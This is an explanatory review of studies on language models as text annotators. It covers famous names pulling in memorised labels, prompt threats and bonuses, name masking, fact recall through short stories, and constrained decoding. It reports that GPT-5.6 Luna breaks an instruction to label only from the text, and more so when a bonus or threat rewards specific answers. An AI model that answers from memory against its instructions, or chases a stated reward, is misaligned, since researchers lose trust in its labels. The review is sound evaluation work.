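|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting text, any attribute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silent text, occupation | 0 | 0 | 17.0 |
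| Silent text, age | 0 | 0 | 14.9 |
| Silent text, country | 0 | 0 | 6.8 |

No model chose a remembered label for any of the contradicting texts, so the zeros for those texts are exact. Claude got the occupation wrong in about 6% of the texts that only implied it, but none of its wrong answers was the famous person's real occupation. With no such error across 995 people, the true rate for texts of this kind is unlikely to be above about 0.3% (3 ÷ 995).

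With silent texts, Luna gave the famous people 359 unsupported labels, of which 354 were true of the celebrity: 163 of 167 occupations, 124 of 125 age brackets and all 67 countries. This is more accurate than its general recall. When asked about the people it recognised by name alone, Luna agreed with Wikidata on 91% of occupations and 87% of countries. At those rates, about 152 of the 167 occupations and 58 of the 67 countries would have been correct. Luna apparently filled in mainly the facts it had memorised most firmly and otherwise chose "cannot_determine".

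All 359 labels were on the supplied lists, so Luna broke only the rule about evidence, and blocking unlisted answers would not have stopped any of them. Checking the labels against Wikidata would have caught only five.

Such labels can distort a dataset even though they are true. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how often short online posts mention a person's job. Luna's labels would make posts about celebrities look more informative than equally vague posts about other people. Human annotators who recognise a celebrity might make the same mistake, so agreement between people and the model doesn't rule it out.

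*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a similar split when it compared 35 models on finding information in documents and reporting when it is missing. Llama 3.1 70B scored above 90% at finding what a document contained, but invented answers to nearly half of the questions about information that was not there. Other models matched its score at finding information and invented far less. A model's success with texts that contradict its memory may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour when a text leaves the fact out.

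### Which names have this effect

The control names show that Luna was responding to the particular person. The next table shows how often Luna gave a remembered occupation when the text did not state one. All the example names except Dion's are made up to illustrate each type.

| Name in the text | Example | Remembered occupation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Exact famous name | Céline Dion | 17.0% |
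| One small change to the name | Céline Dian | about 1% |
| Same first name | Céline Martel | 0% |
| Same surname | Audrey Dion | 0% |
| Unrelated name of similar origin | Audrey Martel | 0% |

If the effect came from a surname or a name's general sound, some of the other controls should have produced it too. The near misses are the most informative controls. When Wang and Song asked Luna about these names directly, it identified the celebrity that the name resembled in 79% of cases, but it hardly ever used that celebrity's occupation in the labelling task. A resemblance that Luna could identify was therefore not enough to produce the effect.

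The occupation effect also depended on whether Luna recognised the person. It was 17.2 points for the 947 public figures Luna recognised in the comparison and zero for the 14 it did not. Fourteen people are too few to be strong evidence on their own, but the result agrees with the controls.

Lasting fame mattered more than the number of page views. The effect on occupation was 30.7 points for people who attracted steady attention throughout the year, 18.0 for those with intermittent attention and 7.3 for those whose views came in a single month. One likely reason is that people with lasting fame appear more often in the model's training text, while someone who became famous for a month in 2026 may barely appear in it. The effect was also larger for musicians (26.5 points) than for people in film and television (13.9). One would expect the effect for a singer with decades of fame, such as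 Céline Dion.

### Why silence might be harder than contradiction

The plumber's text contradicts the model's memory and strongly supports one occupation, which the model only has to match to an option. In the choir text, only the name supports any occupation. If signals from the prompt and from memory add up in the logits, as earlier experiments on small models suggest, a moderate push towards "entertainment" could be too weak to beat a stated occupation but strong enough to beat "cannot_determine".

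The model may also draw different conclusions about who the text describes. A plumber in Winnipeg called Sheryl Crow is probably not the singer, but a Sheryl Crow who likes long walks could be. Luna's stated reason for labelling the singer's namesake an entertainer was that the text identified her as one. It seems to have treated the name as evidence of the occupation. A person reading a real article might reasonably do the same, but the instruction asked for labels based on the text, and the other two models never made this inference.

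These explanations predict different results for a text that contradicts one attribute and gives no information about another. Suppose the text describes Sheryl Crow as a plumber but gives no clue to her age. If Luna treats each attribute separately, it should still sometimes supply the singer's age. If the changed occupation leads it to treat her as a different person, it should choose "cannot_determine". The contradicting texts in the study covered all the attributes at once, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

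This also limits the comparison with George Washington. A statement that he lives in India, with no other detail, doesn't indicate that he is a different man with the same name, and the older models may have treated it as a mistake about the president. Wang and Song's texts describe an ordinary person in some detail. These clearer texts, as well as better training, may have contributed to the newer models' perfect record.

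Experiments on refusals suggest how a familiar name could make a model less likely to choose "cannot_determine". *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified internal signals in Google's Gemma 2 2B that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the signal for unfamiliar names made the model refuse almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the signal for familiar names lowered refusals slightly and, in one example, led the model to invent an answer.

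*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found a stronger effect in Gemma-4-12B. The model normally refused 24% of questions about well-known names and 81% of those about obscure real ones. Pushing its internal state far enough towards "unfamiliar" made it refuse all the questions about well-known names. Pushing it towards "familiar" stopped it refusing even questions about invented names.

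If the same signal affects abstention in a labelling task, a famous name would make the model less likely to choose "cannot_determine" and more likely to choose the remembered label. This link is still a guess. A model refuses these questions because it doesn't know the person, whereas a labelling model should abstain when the text lacks evidence, however well it knows the person. Nobody has looked for the signal inside Luna, which is a closed model.

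### Threats and rewards in the instructions

Wang and Song also tested the kind of sentence people write to get careful or quick work from annotators, adding one at a time to the standard instructions. The table shows Luna's gap between famous and invented names on silent texts, in percentage points, with each addition.

| Added sentence | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
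| Work as fast as possible | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Experts will check the labels, and inaccurate annotators lose their place | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Every specific label earns a bonus | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |

The bonus has an obvious effect because it rewards the model for not choosing "cannot_determine". The threat's effect is less obvious because the threat concerns only accuracy. But nearly all the remembered labels are true of the celebrity (603 of Luna's 617 unsupported labels under the threat), so if a model treats accuracy as agreement with the facts, supplying what it remembers looks like a way to score well.

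An instruction meant to improve the labels can thus make them less valid. The prompt could instead define an accurate label as one the text supports, and state that "cannot_determine" is correct when the text gives no evidence. Wang and Song recommend this but did not test that wording.

The added sentences barely affected the other results. Claude and Gemini still supplied remembered facts in at most 0.1% of cases. When the text contradicted the remembered fact, all three models also did so in at most 0.1% of cases, so even with a bonus, Luna almost never gave a remembered fact in place of a stated one.

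### Ratings without an option to abstain

Famous names may have influenced Gemini despite its zeros. In a further test, the models read short notes about job applicants and rated each applicant's suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10. Some notes mentioned only hobbies, such as baking bread. The instructions limited the models to the information in the note, but the rating scale had no "cannot_determine" option.

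Putting a celebrity's exact name on such a note raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, from a baseline of 1.08. Luna's rose by 0.22 from 4.70, but this effect was not statistically reliable in a separate set of people. Claude gave almost everyone a 5. Using a celebrity's surname or first name alone had no reliable effect on any model.

The differences are small, and a quarter of a point would rarely decide who gets a job. But they suggest that the zeros depend partly on the form of the answer. In the labelling task, Gemini could report that evidence was missing. Here it had to pick a number, and the name changed that number slightly. Claude could express the same lack of evidence by choosing the middle of the scale.

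Merely mentioning a celebrity also changed Luna's ratings. A sentence saying that the applicant had once met the celebrity at an airport raised the rating by 0.19 points when the note was vague and lowered it by 0.25 when the note was detailed. Neither change has an obvious good reason.

Luna also supplied remembered labels less often when the task changed. On the vague applicant notes, a famous name shifted its occupation labels towards the remembered one by 4.4 points, compared with 17.0 in the main test. Neither kind of text gave any evidence about occupation, so the 17-point shift is specific to the texts and instructions used in the main test.

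### A reminder or a hidden name

Two simple changes removed the shortcut. The namesake reminder tells the model that the person may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. It also tells the model to label only what the text says about this person. Name masking replaces the name with "[PERSON]". With either change, Luna's rates for occupation, age and country fell to zero on silent texts, and the effect on the applicants' occupations also disappeared.

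Neither remedy made the models ignore facts in the text. On texts that stated the celebrity's real attributes, accuracy for occupation, age and country stayed at 99% or higher. This matters particularly for the reminder, because its claim that the person isn't the celebrity is false whenever the text is about the celebrity.

The reminder worked, which fits the idea that Luna had mistaken the person in the text for the celebrity. But the reminder also repeats the rule to use only the text. Testing each half separately would show whether the identity correction was responsible for the success.

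The downside appeared in the gender labels. Gender needs separate treatment because all three models often guessed it from first names, for both invented and famous people, which required no memory of a particular person. The next table gives the share of correct labels for texts in which pronouns indicated the gender.

| Model | No remedy | Namesake reminder | Name masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.8% | 92.6% | 100% |
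| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.9% | 77.7% | 100% |

The reminder lowered Luna's accuracy by 8.2 points. Wang and Song attribute the drop to excessive caution, since Luna chose "cannot_determine" in 11.2% of cases, up from 8.0%. That increase accounts for only 3.2 of the 8.2 points, so Luna must also have chosen the wrong gender more often, which caution alone doesn't explain.

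Masking did better because it left the pronouns as the only clue. But software must first find every name, and it will miss some in a messy document. Masking also removes information that some studies need, such as what a name suggests about someone's gender or origin, and it is useless when the task is to work out who the person is. Other details can still identify a celebrity, such as Céline Dion in a text about a "[PERSON]" who won Eurovision for Switzerland in 1988.

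A researcher can also label each text twice, once with the name and once with it masked, and keep the masked label where the two differ. This raised Luna's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%, but it doubles the number of requests to the model. Comparing the two labels flagged 12.5% of items for Luna and 1.6% for Gemini. For every model, it wrongly flagged at most 1% of the texts with clear evidence. Running the comparison on a sample first would show whether names are affecting the labels.

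*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes masking names in the training text too, replacing them with placeholders so that a model never learns facts about particular people or places. Software then masks the names in each prompt and restores them in the answer. For labelling a few thousand texts, masking the names in prompts to an existing model is far cheaper than training a new one.

### Beyond three models and short texts

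Wang and Song explored the data for 300 of the public figures, fixed their predictions, and then tested them on the other 695. The main findings held up well. Luna's effects on texts that left out the fact reappeared, as did the effects of the threat, the bonus and both remedies. For occupation, the gap between famous and invented names was 18.6 points in the first group and 16.3 in the second.

The implications for other models are much less clear. Only one of the three models, Luna, used the shortcut, and it is a budget model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Luna as the cheapest of three versions, at a fifth of the price of the flagship, Sol. Sol may not use the shortcut, or it may share it because of similar training. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is not its developer's top model either, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes it as a faster, cheaper complement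 to Opus 5.5. The study therefore can't show whether stronger models are safer, or whether one company's models are more prone to the problem than another's.

The texts were also short, artificial and in English. A real article contains many half-relevant details, and it may be hard to decide what they "clearly imply". A name may also bring in remembered facts in one language but not in another. Aggarwal and colleagues found that several models could name the home country of the Saudi artist Rashed Al Shashai when asked in Arabic but not in English.

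Outside knowledge could also influence more subjective labels. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had models judge whether political statements were positive, negative or neutral, and found that naming the party behind a statement changed the labels. They were repeating an experiment with people, whose labels changed only when the party was extreme. The models' labels also changed for centre-left and centre-right parties. The models are now old, and a party's name can be a fair clue to what a statement means. Still, a label such as "hostile" cannot be looked up in Wikidata, so it is much harder to tell when a model has relied on memory.

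Models also fill gaps from memory on topics other than famous people. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study, gave models reference material that answered only part of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to stay within the material cut these rates to zero and 6%. Luna's prompt already contained a similar instruction, but Luna still supplied remembered facts about celebrities. A general rule to use only the text may be enough for some models, while others also need to be told that the name doesn't identify the person.

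## Is a fact harder to recall when it is asked through a story?

Wang and Song told their models to ignore any memorised facts about a named person. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the opposite situation. Their short stories name a person or place but leave out the fact, so the model can answer only from memory. Small models recalled some kinds of fact less well when asked through a story than when asked directly. In English, the largest models tested recalled facts almost as well through a story.

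### The target and the bystander

The study covers 1,742 facts of nine kinds, in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The researchers asked for each fact directly and through a two-sentence story. The table shows two of the English templates filled in for Céline Dion, with a made-up bystander called Tavrelin. The native-language story is slightly reworded.

| Fact | Direct question | Story |
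|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Which country is Céline Dion a citizen of? | Tavrelin is at border control checking Céline Dion's documents. Which country of citizenship does Tavrelin see listed? |
| Native language | What is the native language of Céline Dion? | Tavrelin finds a letter that Céline Dion wrote to her family as a child. If she used her native language, which language does Tavrelin see? |

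Dion is the target, the person whose citizenship or language the model has to recall. Tavrelin is a bystander who only links the two sentences, and the answer would be the same whoever checked the passport or found the letter. In the stories about places, the target is a country or city and the bystander travels there.

All nine English templates give the target's name in full, although Liu and colleagues describe the target as introduced indirectly. The model can therefore recall facts about Dion much as it would for a direct question. The request is often less direct, because the model has to infer that the language of a childhood letter stands for Dion's native language.

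The tests used nine open base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, three each from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each prompt included three worked examples of the same kind of fact to show what sort of answer to give, but no list of options. The model then wrote up to ten tokens, choosing the most likely token each time. An answer counted as correct only if it began with the expected words, so "The letter is in French" would be marked wrong if the expected answer was "French". The worked examples discourage full sentences, but some of the smaller models' errors may still be due to the format of the answer rather than a failure to recall the fact.

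### Which facts suffered in English

The next table averages the published English scores of the nine models.

| Fact asked for | Number of facts | Direct | Story | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a place | 336 | 90.3% | 85.0% | −5.3 |
| City of a headquarters | 51 | 81.3% | 76.5% | −4.8 |
| Native language | 130 | 94.9% | 90.8% | −4.1 |
| Place that a city is the capital of | 212 | 81.6% | 78.6% | −3.0 |
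| Language a person speaks | 104 | 82.0% | 80.8% | −1.2 |
| Official language | 602 | 66.3% | 65.6% | −0.7 |
| Citizenship | 60 | 78.0% | 79.3% | +1.3 |
| Continent | 212 | 90.6% | 91.9% | +1.3 |
| Manufacturer | 35 | 71.1% | 74.9% | +3.8 |

Across the nine kinds of fact, the average loss is only 1.4 points, and much of it comes from small models. On native language, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 93.8% to 79.2%, while the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 95.4% to 92.3%. Averaged over all nine kinds, the smaller model dropped from 79.6% to 74.9%, and the larger stayed at 84%. The largest Qwen3 model did slightly better with stories than with direct questions, and the largest Gemma model lost about one point. The claim in the paper's abstract that "contextual mediation consistently degrades factual recall" is too strong for these English results.

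On continents, no model lost more than one point, and the smallest Llama model gained almost five.

Recall of citizenship rose in five of the nine models, including all three from the Qwen3 family. But with only 60 facts, each answer changes a model's score by 1.7 points. The five models gained two to four answers each, three others lost one each, and the smallest Gemma model lost six. All nine models answered the same 60 questions, so their results are not independent evidence. The safest conclusion is that the border-control story did not clearly harm recall.

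The expected answers are another source of noise. The facts come from KLAR, a multilingual data set that Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Lost in Multilinguality*. They removed kinds of fact that often have several right answers, but kept citizenship. KLAR expects "France" for the chess champion Boris Spassky, who grew up in the Soviet Union and later became a French citizen. If a story led a model to answer "Russia" instead of "France", this would count as a failure of recall, although the model might know both facts.

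Manev (2026) found incorrect expected answers and translation errors in KLAR while inspecting it for *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, and built a corrected set with a separate entry for each valid answer. All nine models, whatever their size, scored between 64.6% and 67.9% on the direct official-language questions, which suggests a similar problem. Many of the expected answers are probably wrong or give only one of a country's official languages. Such errors affect both forms of the question, so they needn't bias the comparison, but they make small differences hard to trust.

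### Facts a model knew but missed in the story

An average can hide facts that a model gets right when asked directly but wrong when asked through a story. Liu and colleagues counted such facts among the three kinds they judged most fragile.

| Model | Capital (of 336) | Native language (of 130) | Headquarters (of 51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 33 | 22 | 10 |
| Llama 3B | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 8B | 13 | 6 | 0 |
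| Qwen3 1.7B | 23 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30 | 12 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43 | 2 | 2 |

These models had memorised the facts at least well enough to answer one direct question. But the counts leave out capitals that a model named only in the story. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model missed ten capitals in the story that it had named when asked directly, yet its total was three higher in the story, so it must also have named 13 that it had missed when asked directly. Some of the losses may therefore be the usual variation in a model's answers when it has memorised a fact only weakly.

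KLAR has five direct wordings for each kind of fact, so the researchers could have counted how many answers a model loses when the question changes from one direct wording to another. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how many of the smallest Llama model's 22 lost answers about native language came from the story itself rather than from the change in wording.

The Gemma models' losses on native language and headquarters shrink with model size, but their losses on capitals rise from 30 in the smallest model to 45 and 43 in the larger two. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness depends on the kind of fact and on how each model family represents it.

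The wording of the story offers a simpler explanation for at least some of these losses. After the bystander arrives at the target, the story has them head to "the country's political capital". KLAR has 336 facts about capitals, but there are fewer than 200 countries, so many of the facts are probably about places that are not present-day countries. Wang and colleagues' examples include Texas, Arizona, Andalusia and the Byzantine Empire. For someone who arrives in Texas, the country's capital is Washington, but the expected answer is Austin. A larger model may be more likely to follow the word "country" and be marked wrong.

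This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Llama models lost fewer capitals than the smaller ones. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model also lost 5.2 points on the reverse question, which gives the capital and asks for its "country or state" in both forms, compared with 12.2 points on capitals. Sorting the missed capitals into countries and other places would show how much of the difference comes from that one word.

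### Stories in other languages

In the other four languages, the language usually affected models' scores more than the story did. On direct questions about citizenship, the nine models averaged 78% in English and between 51% and 56% in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Putting the question into the border-control story raised those averages by less than two points in Japanese and Korean, and lowered them by about two points in Arabic and four in Chinese.

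The average score on facts about native language fell by about six points in Japanese, seven in Chinese, eight in Arabic and eleven in Korean. Across all nine kinds of fact, the largest model in each family lost between 0.6 and 3.6 points in these languages. The stories were translated from English and native speakers checked the translations, but an awkward phrase in one language could still account for part of a difference.

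A model can also find the right fact and then fail to express it in the language of the question. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to examine Llama 2's layers as it answered a Chinese question about the capital of Canada. The middle layers favoured the English word "Ottawa", but the model answered with the Chinese name for Toronto. Across their tests, such errors often arose in the last layers, where the model switches to the target language.

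A later experiment suggests that this kind of problem also affects stories. In *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages...*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) translated the same 1,742 story questions into five Indian languages. They told instruction-tuned models to convert each question internally into English, or into a mixture of English and the Indian language, and to write only the answer. For the Hindi stories, this raised accuracy from 57.5% to 84.3% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 79.6% to 91.0% in Gemma 3 12B and from 69.5% to 85.9% in Qwen2.5 14B.

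The stories stayed the same, so the models must already have had many of these facts in memory. An instruction to work through the question in English could both convert the language and simplify the story, and Mazumder and colleagues didn't separate these two effects.

### Does it matter who the bystander is?

A bystander's name might suggest an answer. If a Mr Kim checks the passport, a model could become more likely to answer "Korea". To avoid this in their main test, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.2 invent names and kept only those that never occurred in several very large text collections.

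They then replaced the invented names with common real ones, using 25 female and 25 male names for each of the five languages, in the original script and in Latin letters. Within each language, real names sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, with no pattern that held across models.

In the English stories, accuracy with Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese names in Latin letters was mostly within one point of accuracy with English names. The largest difference was 1.1 points, for Arabic names in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

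That is good evidence that the bystander's origin has little effect on average accuracy. But the average covers all nine kinds of fact, and a name has no obvious way to mislead a model about who manufactures a telephone. Any effect would more likely appear in citizenship or the language of a voice message, and it might not show in the average. Every bystander had an ordinary name and the targets stayed the same, so the test also didn't measure the effect of famous names, which can bring in facts that a text doesn't give.

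### Do few possible answers protect a fact?

Liu and colleagues suspect that models can still recall a target's continent when the question is asked through a story because there are so few continents. This explanation is plausible. Even if the story makes the question harder for the model to follow, the words "which continent" leave only about seven answers, and the target's name makes one of them more likely.

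Headquarters and capitals also fit the idea, since there are thousands of cities and accuracy fell for both kinds of fact. Manufacturer doesn't fit, because there are many companies and accuracy rose. However, with 35 facts, the rise is little more than one extra correct answer per model.

Languages are a better test, because three of the nine kinds of fact have a language as the answer. If the number of possible answers determined the size of the drop, all three should drop by about the same amount. In English, official language lost 0.7 points, the language a person speaks lost 1.2, and native language lost 4.1. Native language had one of the largest drops in the study, even though it has fairly few likely answers. The number of possible answers can't explain the difference between the three, although it might still have some effect.

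Liu and colleagues cite *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) for support, though it studies a different question. That study identified neurons in Llama 2 that respond to one kind of fact, such as the constellation a star belongs to, and switched them off. Switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%. On people's occupations, the model still answered about 20% of questions correctly with 50,000 neurons switched off.

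One conjecture in the neuron study is that kinds of fact with fewer distinct answers depend on fewer critical neurons. That would make these facts easier to disrupt, which is nearly the opposite of being protected. Switching off neurons is very different from rewording a question, so this neither refutes nor supports the suggestion about continents.

Calderon and colleagues provide more relevant evidence from reverse questions, which give the object of a fact and ask for its subject. Without thinking first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions about facts it had encoded, but only 74% of reverse ones. When the researchers supplied four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and for nine they were easier. Supplying options thus removed a difficulty caused by the form of the question, and it could well do the same when a question is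 asked through a story.

Unlike the words "which continent", however, a supplied list shows the model the right answer. Manev avoided lists because this turns recall into recognition.

The suggestion about continents remains untested. A fair test would keep the target, the fact and the story the same and change only the number of allowed answers. For instance, the prompt could say that the singer comes from one of three countries or one of thirty, and the test would compare how much the story reduces recall in each case.

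### What the last sentence asks for

Another difference between the templates fits the English results better. In five of the stories, the final question still names the kind of fact, with phrases like "which continent", "country of citizenship" or "as the manufacturer", and accuracy rose by half a point on average. In the other four, the final question is about something in the scene, such as which city the bystander goes to or which language they hear, and accuracy fell by nearly four points on average.

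This may be because of how models add up signals from the name and the question. If the last sentence is only "Which city does Tavrelin go to?", it may favour cities in general, and the model has to bring in the idea of a capital from the sentence before. If that weaker signal has too little effect, the model could answer with the target's most famous city, which for Australia would be Sydney instead of Canberra.

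This pattern comes from nine templates and was noticed after the results were known, so it still needs to be tested. The native language template is a borderline case, because its last sentence mentions the native language before asking about the letter. Another question names the fact by asking which place a city is the capital of, but it still lost three points. If the explanation is right, changing the end of the capital story to "Which capital city does Tavrelin go to?" should recover some of the lost answers.

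Story length explains less. The 27-word official-language story lost 0.7 points, while the 15-word headquarters story lost 4.8. Ordinary rewording may not explain much either. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the source text with more natural versions, and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. But their questions were all direct, and most of their models were larger than those in the story study.

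The nine models had no room to reason because they were limited to ten tokens, barely enough for the answer. With thinking switched on, GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from nine points to two. A model that can first write "the letter would be in her native language" has turned the story back into a direct question, so today's reasoning models may be hindered even less by the story than the largest models in this study.

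## How does restricting the allowed answers change the prediction?

A question such as "Which continent?" only hints at the permitted answers. Software can enforce a candidate set instead. In the simplest case, it discards every answer outside the set and rescales the rest:

restricted probability of an answer = its original probability ÷ total original probability of all allowed answers

Suppose a model has only weakly memorised the nationality of a little-known Canadian singer, and that it assigns a probability of 0.62 to Canada, 0.20 to the United States, 0.05 to France, 0.03 to Ireland and 0.10 to all other answers combined.

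| Answer | Original probability | All four allowed | Canada removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.62 | 69% | not allowed |
| United States | 0.20 | 22% | 71% |
| France | 0.05 | 6% | 18% |
| Ireland | 0.03 | 3% | 11% |

Without Canada, the allowed answers have a total probability of 0.28, so the United States gets 0.20 ÷ 0.28, or 71%. That looks confident, although the model gave it only 20% when any answer was possible. The percentages in the last column would be the same if the three remaining countries each had a hundredth of their original probability. Anyone who reports the 71% should therefore also report the total of 0.28.

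Exact restriction keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two allowed answers, as *AdapTrack* (2025) points out. The United States is four times as likely as France before and after Canada is removed. The order of the remaining answers therefore doesn't change, and the most likely is always the allowed answer that the model already ranked highest.

### Why a list in the prompt is different

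Writing "Choose one: United States, France, Ireland" in the prompt changes the input, so the network computes new probabilities, which might be 0.40 for Canada, 0.30 for France, 0.20 for the United States and 0.05 for Ireland. Canada is still the most likely answer, but France now ranks above the United States, perhaps because the list made the model give more weight to the singer's French name. If software then also blocked Canada and every other unlisted answer, France would become the most likely answer, with a probability of about 0.55.

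Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, separated the effect of showing a model the answer options from that of showing it the question. They measured the total probability the model gave to the listed options in the knowledge test MMLU. Showing the options without the question raised this total from 0% to 67% on average. Showing the question, with or without the options, added only about three points to the total but about 12 points to accuracy. So seeing the options mainly affected whether the model named one of them, while seeing the question mainly affected which one it named.

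### Blocking one token at a time

At each step as the model writes, most software blocks the tokens that can't lead to an allowed answer and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This guarantees an allowed answer, but it can distort the probabilities of the different answers.

In another invented case, a model gives the United States a probability of 0.27, the United Kingdom 0.03 and France 0.10, and only the United Kingdom and France are allowed as answers. For simplicity, each word is one token.

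| Answer | Original probability | Exact restriction | Token blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.27 | not allowed | not allowed |
| United Kingdom | 0.03 | 23% | 75% |
| France | 0.10 | 77% | 25% |

The first token can be "United", with a probability of 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30, or "France", with 0.10. The software keeps both because each can begin an allowed answer, so "United" gets 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75%. The software then blocks "States", leaving "Kingdom" as the only way to continue. The probability of "United States" goes to "United Kingdom" because both names start with the same word. Software that always picks the most likely token would answer "United Kingdom".

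Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the correct weight for each token:

weight of a token = its probability × probability that the rest of the answer stays within the allowed set

After "United", the model continues with "Kingdom" a tenth of the time, so the weight of "United" is 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03. The weight of "France" stays at 0.10, so the shares are again 23% for "United" and 77% for "France". Token blocking in effect replaces the second factor, here 0.1, with 1 whenever it is above zero.

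Park and colleagues show the damage with strings of zeros and ones. They prompted Mixtral, an open model from 2023, for a string ending in 1, which it produced around 90% of the time. They then allowed only five-digit strings that start with 1, plus the string 00000. With token blocking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. About half the time the model started with 0, and the software then forced it to write 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the example by making every digit equally likely. Each of the 17 allowed strings should then have a probability of 1/17, but token blocking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

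### Correcting the distortion

Park and colleagues correct for this by keeping track of what the software blocked. After one draw of "United Kingdom", their method records that nine tenths of the probability after "United" was on blocked answers, and lowers the weight of "United" accordingly. In this small example the second draw already has the right odds, but longer outputs take many draws.

Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, study sets of fixed strings, which are closer to a list of countries. Their method draws an answer by token blocking and multiplies together the share of probability that was still allowed at each step. It accepts the answer with that probability, and otherwise tries again. In the country example:

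- "United Kingdom" comes up 75% of the time, and the method accepts it with probability 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04, which gives 0.03 per attempt.
- "France" comes up 25% of the time, and the method accepts it with probability 0.40 × 1 = 0.40, which gives 0.10 per attempt.

These are the original probabilities, so the accepted answers have the right ratio of 3 to 10. In practice Ye and colleagues limit the number of attempts, which leaves a small bias.

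They also prove that the distortion can be large when most of the model's probability lies outside the set. The theorem shows only that such cases exist for any given amount of outside probability, not that the distortion is large whenever the model puts little probability inside the set. Their experiments give a better idea of its usual size. In one, models had to match names in a text to the right page among about six million Wikipedia titles. One model scored 0.764 out of 1 without restriction, 0.768 with token blocking and 0.800 with the correction. In another, Llama 3.2 3B had to name relevant entities from a database after seeing three examples. Token blocking raised its score from 0.340 to 0.600 despite the distortion, and the correction raised it to 0.735.

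Özgü and colleagues train a small extra model to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid output. Averaged over several computer languages, this brought the probabilities four to five times closer to the exact ones and took at most 1.25 times as long as plain blocking. Such methods matter for program code, which has far too many valid outputs to score. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes the exact calculation as generally impractical for this reason. The exact calculation is easy for a list of four countries, because software can score each complete name and apply the formula directly. Single-token options, such as the letters A to D, avoid the problem because nothing remains to block after the first step.

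### Does blocking make answers worse?

Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, had models sort customers' messages by topic with and without token blocking. The prompt was the same in both cases and listed all the options. The table shows the accuracy of five models on two of the four test sets, Banking77 (requests to a bank) and CLINC150 (150 kinds of request). The first figure in each cell is the accuracy without token blocking, and the second is the accuracy with it.

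| Model | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.8% → 24.8% | 8.8% → 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 48.4% → 53.4% | 64.4% → 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8% → 56.8% | 72.4% → 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6% → 71.6% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.2% → 81.3% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

Restricting the allowed answers improved accuracy most for the smallest model, because only 7 to 10% of its unrestricted answers matched any option. But on CLINC150, three of the stronger models lost accuracy.

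The answers lost under token blocking must have differed in some way from the listed options. All the models took the most likely token at each step, so blocking would not have changed a free answer that exactly matched an option. Xu and Bouyarmane matched free answers to the options loosely, so an answer may have counted as correct despite a capital letter or a missing underscore. Token blocking allows only the exact strings. If it blocks a capitalised first word, the most likely token still allowed may belong to a different label.

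Restricting the allowed answers has almost no effect on accuracy in newer and larger models. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) counts how often restriction corrects a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. For Llama 3.2 1B on Banking77, restriction corrected 1.7% of answers and spoiled 11.6%. For Gemma 4 31B, neither figure exceeded 0.05% on any of five test sets, presumably because the model almost always writes a valid label without the restriction.

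*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that restriction does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same, and reports gains of up to 17.4%. This need not contradict Park and colleagues, because *Constrained Decoding* compares restricted answers with free writing, while Park and colleagues compare them with exact restriction. In the country example, free writing would most likely produce "United States", which counts as wrong because it is not allowed. "United Kingdom" is no worse than that, but it is worse than "France", the answer that exact restriction would favour.

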